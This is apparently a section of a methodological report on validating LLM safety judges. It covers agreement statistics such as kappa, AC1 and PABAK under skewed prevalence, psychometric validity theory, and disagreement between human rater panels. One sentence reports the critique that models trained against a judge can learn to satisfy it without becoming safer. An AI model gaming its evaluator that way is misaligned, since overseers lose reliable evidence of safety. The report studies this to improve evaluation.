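Defenders of kappa can reply that the raters' flags match far less often at the lower of those two prevalences. When half the items are violations and one rater flags an item, the other flags it too 90.5% of the time. At 1% prevalence, that happens only 19.5% of the time, because most flags are false alarms and the raters raise them on different items. A team that has to act on the flags needs to know this. On this view, kappa describes how well a set of labels picks out the violations in a particular population, so it should fall when the task becomes harder.

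*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that, with raw agreement fixed, kappa falls and AC1 rises as the flag rate moves away from 50%. When the raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. For example, if 1% of outputs are violations and a judge flags 1% of outputs at random, it will catch 1% of the violations. Its kappa is 0 and its AC1 is 0.98. Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 should not replace kappa and that Landis and Koch's labels for kappa values should not be applied to AC1.

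Menzner and Leidner base the choice on whether agreement that a label is absent is useful. People looking at the rabbit-duck drawing may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it shows no other animal. Adding more animals to the list of labels would raise agreement without making anyone more reliable at deciding between rabbit and duck. On an aircraft maintenance checklist, however, nearly every defect box should stay empty, and two engineers' agreement that a defect is absent is useful information.

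Agreement that an output is harmless has some value too, but when 99% of outputs are harmless, a judge can get it by labeling every output harmless. Kappa's defenders have the better argument when the goal is to catch rare violations. Its critics are right that kappa is a poor way to compare judges tested at different prevalences. Sensitivity and specificity are better for that because they don't depend directly on prevalence.

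A study of literature screening shows how much the choice can matter in practice. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model to decide which abstracts belonged in a review. On a test set of 56 abstracts, 17 of which belonged, its kappa against the human labels was 0.875. On the remaining 8,277, of which only 34 belonged, these were the results:

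| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86.4% |
| Sensitivity | 91.2% |
| Precision | 2.7% |
| Kappa | 0.045 |
| PABAK | 0.728 |
| AC1 | 0.843 |

Yamoah and colleagues call the AC1 "strong", but a program that rejected every abstract would have had an AC1 of 0.996. The kappa of 0.045 is also misleading, because the model found 31 of the 34 relevant abstracts and would have spared people from reading 86% of the others. Most of the fall in kappa comes from the change in prevalence. Kappa on the larger set would have been only about 0.12 even if the model had kept its error rates from the test set. The rest of the fall comes from a drop in specificity from 95% to 86%, which nobody could identify from kappa alone.

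### Opposite errors, same kappa

Kappa's formula treats the two raters alike, so swapping the number of misses with the number of false alarms doesn't change kappa. The SARSteer judge had 3 misses and 43 false alarms. With 43 misses and 3 false alarms, kappa would still be 0.81, but the judge's sensitivity would fall from 98% to 81%. The swap doesn't change PABAK, AC1 or two-rater alpha either.

Two judges can also have the same kappa on the same outputs while making opposite errors. Take 10,000 outputs, including 100 violations that the reviewers have labelled correctly:

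| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 99 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Judge A catches every violation but raises 99 false alarms, while Judge B misses half the violations. Their kappas are exactly equal, and both count as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. PABAK and raw agreement are slightly higher for Judge B, even though a team screening for instructions that could help someone build a weapon would want Judge A.

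The tie is easier to understand from what happens to kappa when violations are rare. If nearly all the items are harmless outputs that neither rater flags, kappa is approximately

2 × violations caught / (2 × violations caught + misses + false alarms).

Machine-learning researchers call this expression the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Judge A has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of about 50%, and Judge B has the reverse, so their F1 scores are the same. A low kappa at low prevalence is therefore worth investigating, but it may come from a judge that misses most violations or from one that catches them all but raises too many false alarms.

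### A large study of kappa and raw agreement

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers and did not look for safety violations. On MT-Bench, where people chose which of two chatbot answers they preferred or called it a tie, every judge's rate of exact agreement with the human labels was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, matched the human labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

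Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their arithmetic is wrong. They say that with three balanced labels, chance agreement is about one third, and that an exact match of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. With chance agreement at one third, 85% gives κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 0.70. To get 0.48 from 85%, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which requires very lopsided labels. They also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it.

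A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them. Suppose people called 19% of comparisons ties and a judge never did. If the judge matched people on 85% of the rest, it would match them on 69% of all comparisons. Chance agreement would be about 41%, and kappa would be 0.48.

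The results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support this explanation. Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so the two labels were about equally common and kappa should be close to 2 × exact match − 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an exact match of 95.6%, this formula gives a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. For Qwen 3 8B, which had an exact match of 82.9%, it gives 0.66, and the reported value is 0.62. The average gap on RewardBench is only about 10 points. Much of the gap on MT-Bench therefore probably comes from how ties are treated, so that gap is not a good measure of how much luck inflates agreement.

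Other findings from the study don't depend on that gap. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. A judge that is good at matching people's preferences may therefore be poor at recognising a right answer. Norman and colleagues also ran judges repeatedly on the same comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, and because it repeated the same mistakes across runs, it agreed with itself almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.992.

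### Skewed labels in studies of safety judges

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* deals with lopsided labels by reporting both raw agreement and alpha, and it treats a judge as consistent only if both are high. The study had no human labels. It tested whether six judge models were consistent with one another, and whether each gave the same verdict on a response after translation into five other languages.

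Raw agreement and alpha are often far apart. On responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement of the six judges, 80%, and the highest alpha, 0.58. GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same verdict in every language, so its raw agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined because the expected disagreement was zero.

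Reporting both raw agreement and a chance-corrected statistic is better than reporting only one, but readers still have to work out what the two figures mean together. Command-A's 98.7% agreement and alpha of 0.09 imply that it used its rarer label for less than 1% of the responses, and that when it gave a response that label in one language, it gave the same label to a translation only about one time in ten. The study could have reported this directly, which would have been much more informative than the two figures.

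The same problem also arose in *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), where nearly every item was a failure. Three judge models decided whether a weak model had failed at tasks in reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of responses, but their kappas ranged from −0.11 to −0.05. Khandelwal attributes the low kappas to the high failure rate and recommends reporting how often the judges split on each type of task. They never split on reasoning, but did so 13% of the time on tool use and 33% on following instructions.

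That breakdown is useful, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the low kappas as an artefact. The three judges gave seven passes in total, and the panel split on seven responses, so no two judges passed the same response. Seven passes are too few to show whether the judges differ about what counts as success, because so few would usually not overlap even if the judges passed responses at random. But the agreement figures give no evidence that the judges recognise the same successes.

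### Which figures to report

The full table of four counts (violations caught, misses, false alarms and correct non-flags) is the most useful thing a study can publish. Readers can use it to calculate every statistic in this section and work out how those statistics would change at another prevalence. Without it, they can't tell whether a kappa of 0.66 came from Judge A or Judge B.

Reports on a safety judge should give its apparent sensitivity first, with a confidence interval, and then its specificity. Norman and colleagues want the chance-corrected figure to be the main result, which is reasonable for judges that compare two answers, where neither type of error is worse. It is less suitable when a miss could lead to deaths. Some studies average sensitivity and specificity into "balanced accuracy". A judge that never flags anything scores 50% on this measure at any prevalence. This is an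 improvement on raw agreement, but readers still can't tell from the average which error the judge makes.

Researchers should report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, mainly as a warning when a high percentage comes from the common label. They should also give the prevalence in the sample and the prevalence they expect in use, and recalculate kappa and precision for the expected prevalence. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main statistic before seeing the results, because researchers may otherwise be tempted to report whichever looks best. At 1% prevalence, the same results could score 0.11 or 0.84, depending on the statistic chosen.

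None of these figures can correct a wrong human label, because they all take the reviewers' verdicts as given. If 20 of the 271 SARSteer responses that both the judge and the annotators called safe were really violations, kappa would still be 0.81, but the judge's true sensitivity would be about 89%, not 98%.

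## What does validity mean, and why is agreement only one part of it?

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a measurement. When a judge and its reviewers agree more than chance would predict, they are probably responding to something in common. Whether that something is rule-breaking depends on what the reviewers' labels measure. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for about a century, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test against them.

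A hypothetical case will help compare their theories. A company runs a chatbot that answers health questions and uses a judge to flag dangerous medical advice. On a sample of answers, the judge agrees with the company's reviewers 95% of the time.

### Consistent but wrong

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, treats a score as a sum:

observed score = true score + random error, or X = T + E.

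The true score is the average score the same instrument would give if it measured the same thing repeatedly. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (X) that comes from true scores (T), or var(T) / var(X). It is 1 if there is no random error and 0 if the scores are pure noise.

Despite its name, the true score need not be correct. Suppose the chatbot tells an adult to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum, and a correct danger score would be 9 out of 10. The judge scores the answer five times and gives it 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so its true score for that answer is about 2. Averaging more runs would reduce the random error in that estimate, but the judge would still score the answer about seven points too low, which is a systematic error that averaging can't remove.

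Reviewers can also agree with one another and be wrong. If three nurses all learned the same outdated dose limit, they will agree about every answer that depends on it, and a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh point out that classical test theory defines the true score as the test's expected score, so every test measures its own true score perfectly. If an answer's "dangerousness" meant the average score the judge would give it over repeated scorings, the judge would be valid by definition, and so would a judge that scored answers by their length.

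Reliability still matters because random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with another variable cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with real danger cannot exceed 0.7. Higher reliability raises this limit, but the actual correlation may still be far below it.

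### Reliability coefficients for a flawed judge and a perfect one

Some researchers now calculate reliability coefficients for model judges, partly because many of these statistics need no correct labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested what researchers can learn from three of them. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might contain. Because Zhu chose which points went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known without human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, producing 180 usable outputs.

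The first statistic was the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²).

Here K is the number of points, p is the share of answers credited with a given point, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

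The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts, nearly always because it credited an answer with a point it lacked. It did this for 10.4% of missing points, but denied credit for only 0.1% of the points that answers contained. KR-20 was almost the same with and without these errors because it depends mostly on how much the answers differ. Zhu could raise KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 in simulations by making the answers more varied while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72%. A judge with a 20% error rate had a slightly higher KR-20 (0.457) than a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) because its set of answers was more varied.

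The values were nearly identical partly by coincidence, and the sample was small enough that the true values could differ by about 0.07 in either direction. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. Instead, they clustered within answers, which pushed the coefficient back up and shows that systematic errors can make an instrument look more reliable.

The other two statistics were worse guides, because both were slightly higher for the judge than for error-free verdicts. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass or fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time. The Livingston-Lewis method, which estimates accuracy without correct labels, gave 81% for the judge and 78% for the error-free verdicts. An index of dependability gave 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts.

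Zhu tested one judge on science checklists, so the effects may differ in size for safety, but the main argument doesn't depend on their size. With only one judge and one set of instructions, the data can't separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either correct labels or a deliberate change to the scorer, such as rewording its instructions. Rewording can show whether the verdicts are stable, but the medical company needs correct labels to find out whether they are right, and it didn't build its chatbot's answers from a recipe that would supply those labels.

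### Who validates the criterion?

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the question of validity is whether a test measures what it purports to measure. For decades researchers usually answered it by correlating the test with a criterion, an outside measure accepted as the standard, such as college grades. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish two versions of this method. In predictive validation, the criterion is measured after the test. In concurrent validation, the two are measured at about the same time, often because one test may replace the other, as when a school substitutes a multiple-choice spelling test for dictation. Checking an automated safety judge against the human reviewers it will replace is concurrent validation.

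The method works if everyone can accept the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl could not accept, for example, a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". Suppose a psychologist uses such ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a test drawing are rigid. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the two measures correlate, we can reasonably conclude that both reflect some common factor, but we have no grounds for calling either one the standard.

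The medical reviewers are in the same position as the psychiatrist. The company could check them against specialist doctors, and check the doctors against what happened to patients. But outcomes are an imperfect criterion too, since many people recover from a dangerous dose and some who follow good advice die. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for the attempt to relate every criterion to a more ultimate one. This is called the criterion problem, and some safety benchmarks ignore it by calling a majority vote "ground truth".

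Correlation is also a very low standard for validity. Borsboom and colleagues note that if measuring something only meant correlating with it, everything would measure everything else to some extent and all tests would be valid.

A doubtful criterion can still be a good place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took the expansion of mercury seriously because it roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved better than touch. Observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. Similarly, Alfred Binet's intelligence test survived because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions, but by the 1950s psychologists would trust a high score over a teacher's complaint that the pupil was stupid.

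This is an important argument in favour of human agreement. A medical judge that bore no relation to reviewers' opinions should be discarded, like the measures Binet discarded. A judge could also end up better than its reviewers, but showing this would take evidence other than agreement with them, just as agreement with touch could never have shown that the thermometer was better than touch.

### Constructs and the predictions they make

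Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases where no criterion is good enough. A construct is a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers assume a test reflects. They give it meaning through a system of laws, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, that relate it to other things, some of them observable. Each law yields a prediction about the test's scores. In an invented example, a test of anxiety correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career goals. The low correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the rival theory that the test measures academic ambition.

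For the medical judge, the network might include these predictions:

- Raising a dose from safe to toxic, with every other word unchanged, should change the verdict.
- Replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name should not.
- A dose that is safe for an adult should be flagged when the patient is a toddler.
- A model trained to give bad medical advice should produce more flagged answers than an ordinary one.

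The last prediction resembles how Thurstone and Chave validated a scale of attitudes to the church. They showed that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. Cronbach and Meehl add that too close a match between scores and groups can be a bad sign. If the judge flagged everything the badly trained model wrote, including its harmless answers, it would probably be recognising the model's style.

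This kind of validation also requires people to agree about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, one doctor may call advice dangerous only if it is likely to injure someone, while another includes any serious departure from clinical guidelines. Agreement with the second doctor's labels does not show that the judge measures what the first doctor means by "dangerous".

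### Where human agreement fits

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one scale of agreement between measurements. Reliability is agreement when the methods are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when they are as different as possible. Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence, and it is stronger when the methods have less in common.

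The reviewers' labels can therefore serve as a criterion only if someone has shown that the reviewers recognise this sort of dangerous advice, for example by testing them on answers with known dosing errors. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then a fair estimate of its true sensitivity. Otherwise, the reviewers are a second fallible instrument, and their agreement with the judge is convergent evidence.

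Agreement between an automated judge and human reviewers may be fairly weak convergent evidence, because both usually read the same text with the same written rule, and neither examines a patient or runs a laboratory test. Campbell and Fiske describe a scale that runs from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers falls some way towards the reliability end, and agreement between two models from the same company would fall closer still.

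Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure several traits by several methods, to find out how much of a correlation comes from the method. They reprinted data from 1934 on schoolchildren whose courtesy, honesty and other traits had been measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The high correlation between the courtesy and honesty ratings seems to have come mostly from the classmates' general impression of each child.

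The medical company could run the same check by having both the judge and the reviewers score answers for danger and, separately, for unprofessional tone. Suppose the judge's danger scores correlate 0.6 with the reviewers' danger scores, but also 0.6 with the reviewers' tone scores. The judge's danger scores would then be as closely related to tone as to danger. A standard agreement check would miss this problem because it reports only the first correlation.

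Benchmark scores can converge for an unwanted reason. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined statistical models that infer language models' underlying capabilities from correlations between their scores on many benchmarks. The inferred "capabilities" were often stand-ins for model size. The benchmarks converged largely because bigger models do better on nearly everything.

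### Too narrow and too broad

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names two general ways a measurement can go wrong. Construct under-representation means the measurement leaves out part of what it should cover. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores are affected by something other than what it should cover. Messick thought every assessment suffers from both.

A judge that rates medical answers would under-represent danger if it caught toxic doses but missed dangerous omissions, such as an answer about chest pain that never mentions calling an ambulance. Its scores would contain irrelevant variance if they depended on spelling or on how confident the answer sounded. Messick divides irrelevant variance into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A student who reads slowly may do badly in a history exam despite knowing the history, and another may do well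 by spotting clues in the wording of the questions. The judge might flag a sensible answer because it is written in dialect, and pass a dangerous one because it is written in calm clinical prose with a disclaimer at the end.

Neither problem necessarily lowers agreement. If the reviewers' instructions mention only harmful statements, the reviewers will ignore omissions just as the judge does, and the two will agree on every answer whose only problem is an omission.

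Messick concluded that validity cannot rest on any single form of evidence, but doesn't require any particular form either, provided the overall case is compelling. So a company needs other evidence even if its judge has excellent agreement with human raters. If it has no suitable reviewers, it could still validate the judge in other ways.

Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which remains controversial. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: whether scores mean what people say they mean, and whether people should use them in a certain way. With a safety judge, a flag might correctly identify dangerous advice, but blocking the answer might still be a mistake if the user then gets worse advice elsewhere.

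### Validation as an argument

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed a more practical approach. Researchers write out the chain of inferences that leads from an observed performance to a conclusion and a decision, and then evaluate whether the chain is complete and each link is plausible. For the medical judge it might look like this:

| Inference | How it could fail | Does agreement with reviewers test it? |
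|---|---|---|
| The verdict is correct under the written rule | The judge misreads a dose | Yes, if the reviewers apply the rule correctly |
| The judge would give the same verdict again | The verdict changes between runs | No, repeated runs are needed |
| Error rates in the sample hold in use | The sample has no questions about children | Only if the sample resembles real use |
| Advice that breaks the rule is the advice that endangers people | The rule leaves out omissions | No, because the reviewers apply the same rule |
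| Blocking flagged answers does more good than harm | A parent asking about an overdose gets no answer | No |

Agreement directly supports the first inference and conditionally supports the third, but even a 95% match doesn't support the other three.

Shepard (2016) argues that Kane's approach is practical, despite complaints that modern validity theory is too broad, because it helps researchers decide which claims most need investigating. For a judge that filters live answers, the most important claim to investigate is that unflagged answers are safe, since an unsafe answer that gets through may injure someone. The priorities would be different for a judge that only ranks models.

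Nobody can therefore validate a judge once and for all. In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) argue that the validity of a health questionnaire is a property of how its scores are interpreted in a context of use, and that people may respond differently in different contexts. Similarly, a judge validated on adults' questions about common painkillers would need new evidence before a children's hospital relied on it.

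### Does danger cause the flag?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this tradition. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, validity is a property of the test itself and does not depend on correlations with other measures. They argue that researchers should study how the attribute affects the score.

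A judge that flags every answer containing a number of milligrams will agree closely with doctors on a sample where the dangerous answers are mostly overdoses and the safe ones mostly say to rest and drink water. But editing a single answer is enough to show that it fails the causal test, because changing 500 milligrams to 50,000 will not change its verdict.

The causal view is difficult to apply to safety for two reasons. One is that "dangerousness" may not exist as a single attribute. Whether a dose damages the liver is a matter of fact, but how much risk makes advice unacceptable is partly a value judgement. The company could instead split the construct into narrower attributes, such as "recommends more than the maximum daily dose", and test the judge on each.

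The causal condition is also too easy to meet. If a lethal dose raised the chance of a flag from 1% to 2%, danger would have a causal effect on the verdict, but the judge would still miss 98% of lethal doses. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and a safety team needs to measure that degree. The causal view is more useful for finding out what a judge responds to than for deciding whether to deploy it, which requires a separate measure of sensitivity.

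### Measurement theory in AI evaluation

These ideas reached AI research largely through work on fairness. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach proposed a framework for examining the constructs behind computational systems, which treats reliability as stability over time and divides construct validity into seven parts. Applied to the medical judge, the parts are:

| Type of validity | Question |
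|---|---|
| Face | Do the verdicts look plausible? |
| Content | Does the judge cover every important kind of dangerous advice? |
| Convergent | Do its verdicts match other measures of danger? |
| Discriminant | Do its verdicts also reflect other things, such as tone? |
| Predictive | Do flagged answers lead to more injuries or calls to poison centres? |
| Hypothesis | Do the verdicts support what doctors already know about danger? |
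| Consequential | What happens as a result of using the judge? |

Agreement with human raters is evidence of convergent validity. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to model judges and found that early studies had validated them mainly by checking their agreement with humans. They describe convergent validation as comparison with an already validated measure. This condition is stricter than Campbell and Fiske's and closer to criterion validation. They doubt that human labels meet this stricter condition.

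Their paper challenges four assumptions researchers make when they adopt model judges: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap. For the first assumption, they traced how three papers used SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters had a definition of fluency, compared five summaries at once, and used a scale from 1 to 5. Only one of the three papers gave its judge that definition. The papers also had judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A correlation between these scores and the human ratings is hard to interpret because the judges and the raters were doing different tasks.

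The evidence on capability is that some judges replace the definitions in their instructions with their own, and some safety judges treat an unsafe text as harmless because it contains an apology. The objection to scale is that developers now use judges to generate training data, train models and test the results, so a model can learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer. The objection on cost is that the price of running a judge doesn't include its effects on crowdworkers, the environment and research itself. This last objection concerns whether people should use judges, and Cizek would treat that as a separate question from whether the verdicts are accurate.

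Chehbouni and colleagues drew on a selection of frequently cited papers and do not claim to be exhaustive. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. Its 29 expert reviewers coded 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted evidence as slight as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Model judges scored at least some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks. Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty were used to compare results in just 16.0%.

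The percentages depend on some difficult judgements. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. The review also used GPT-4o mini for its first screening, which cut 2,189 articles to 522 before people read those that remained. Compared with human labels on 50 articles, the model had an F1 score of 84%. A screener that missed 25% of the eligible articles could reach that score if 95% of its selections were correct. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have wrongly excluded some articles.

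## Which people should the judge agree with?

A judge's agreement rate depends on which reviewers it is compared with, so the same judge can look good or useless depending on the group. A safety team therefore has to decide whose verdicts count before it can interpret the rate. This is hard when experts disagree about what is dangerous, and harder when they disagree about values.

### One judge, two panels

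SummEval, the collection of rated summaries that Chehbouni and colleagues examined, contains summaries of 100 news articles by each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the two groups' ratings are kept separate. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate the same summaries. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

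| Rater | Correlation with the experts | Correlation with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| One expert | 0.60 to 0.93 (with the other two) | not reported |
| All three experts | not applicable | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker | not reported | 0.61 to 0.63 (with the other four) |

The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, but the average correlation with the crowdworkers never went above 0.06, so a better judge would not have closed the gap between the two groups.

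Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the judge's low correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence. People who click at random do not agree with one another, and the crowdworkers' average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts. Researchers often correct a correlation for noisy raters by dividing it by the square root of their reliability. Here the correction would raise the correlation only from 0.030 to 0.033.

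The crowdworkers evidently responded to something in common, but it had little to do with which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A team therefore could not use the crowdworkers' ratings to rank the systems. Narayanan does not claim that either panel judged the summaries correctly.

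These data concern summaries, not safety, and the two panels followed different protocols. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's scores before the second round. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The gap between the panels could therefore come from the procedure as much as from expertise. Either way, a developer who had hired only one panel would not have known that the other would give a very different result.

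### Strict and lenient clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind in safety verdicts. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A reply was safe if it acknowledged that information was missing, qualified its advice or asked a question, and a violation if it gave a confident answer anyway. The same four models then judged the replies. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written each one or seeing the judges' verdicts.

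The stricter clinician counted 24 violations and the more lenient one counted 15. They agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, with a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab's counts of misses and false alarms give these results for each judge:

| Judge | Apparent sensitivity, stricter clinician | Kappa | Apparent sensitivity, lenient clinician | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 63% (15 of 24) | 0.55 | 67% (10 of 15) | 0.45 |
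| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% (12 of 24) | 0.43 | 47% (7 of 15) | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% (8 of 24) | 0.26 | 47% (7 of 15) | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% (7 of 24) | 0.26 | 40% (6 of 15) | 0.40 |

Gemini's kappa ranks second with one clinician and last with the other. The sample is too small to establish either ranking, but a team with only one clinician would have seen only one of the two.

The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the replies, and the other accepted 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, calling between 66% and 84% of the replies safe. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

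Adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. When the panel called a reply safe if at least two of the four judges did, it missed 16 of the stricter clinician's 24 violations, whereas Grok alone missed nine. Flagging a reply whenever any judge objected still missed eight, all among the 31 replies that the four judges unanimously called safe. Afrasyab treats this comparison as exploratory because it tried eight voting rules on 50 items. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar pattern in law, where model judges were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with three trained law students.

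Some of the clinicians' disagreement probably comes from the test itself. The deletions were automatic, and Afrasyab's audit found that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind the sample could still be answered. But this doesn't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the human majority, which included Afrasyab's labels, widened from 21 to 29 percentage points on clinical questions that really did lack necessary information.

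Model judges can also be stricter than human raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a judge of conversations about suicide mostly agreed with experienced clinicians, and when it disagreed, it usually rated the chatbot's behaviour as less safe than they did.

### Expertise and culture

Specialists can hold different standards, so hiring them doesn't settle which reviewers to use. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 model responses on eight five-point scales after 90 minutes of joint training. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

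A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the responses were all of similar quality, so it doesn't prove that the psychiatrists gave very different scores. The average deviation between raters, which measures disagreement more directly, was about 0.6 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The difference is modest, but the psychiatrists agreed least on some of the most dangerous subjects.

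The psychiatrists were very far apart on the scale for how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A judge that matched one of them on this scale would disagree with the other on nearly every response.

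Safety ratings also vary with raters' cultural backgrounds. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that described raters by both demographics and geography, and found eight. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones, using a map based largely on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their safety ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. The average effect was small, about 5% of the variation between raters.

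A small average effect can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the raters into four broad groups by their countries' values and looked for items that exactly one group would call unsafe. They estimated the probability that a majority of each group would call an item unsafe, assuming beforehand that every rate of "unsafe" votes was equally likely. One social media post attacked the Roman Catholic Church as slow to "wise up". None of eight raters from secular countries called it harmful, but all five from a more traditional group did. The estimated probability of an "unsafe" majority is 0.2% in the secular group and 98% in the traditional one, so these two groups would almost certainly disagree about the post.

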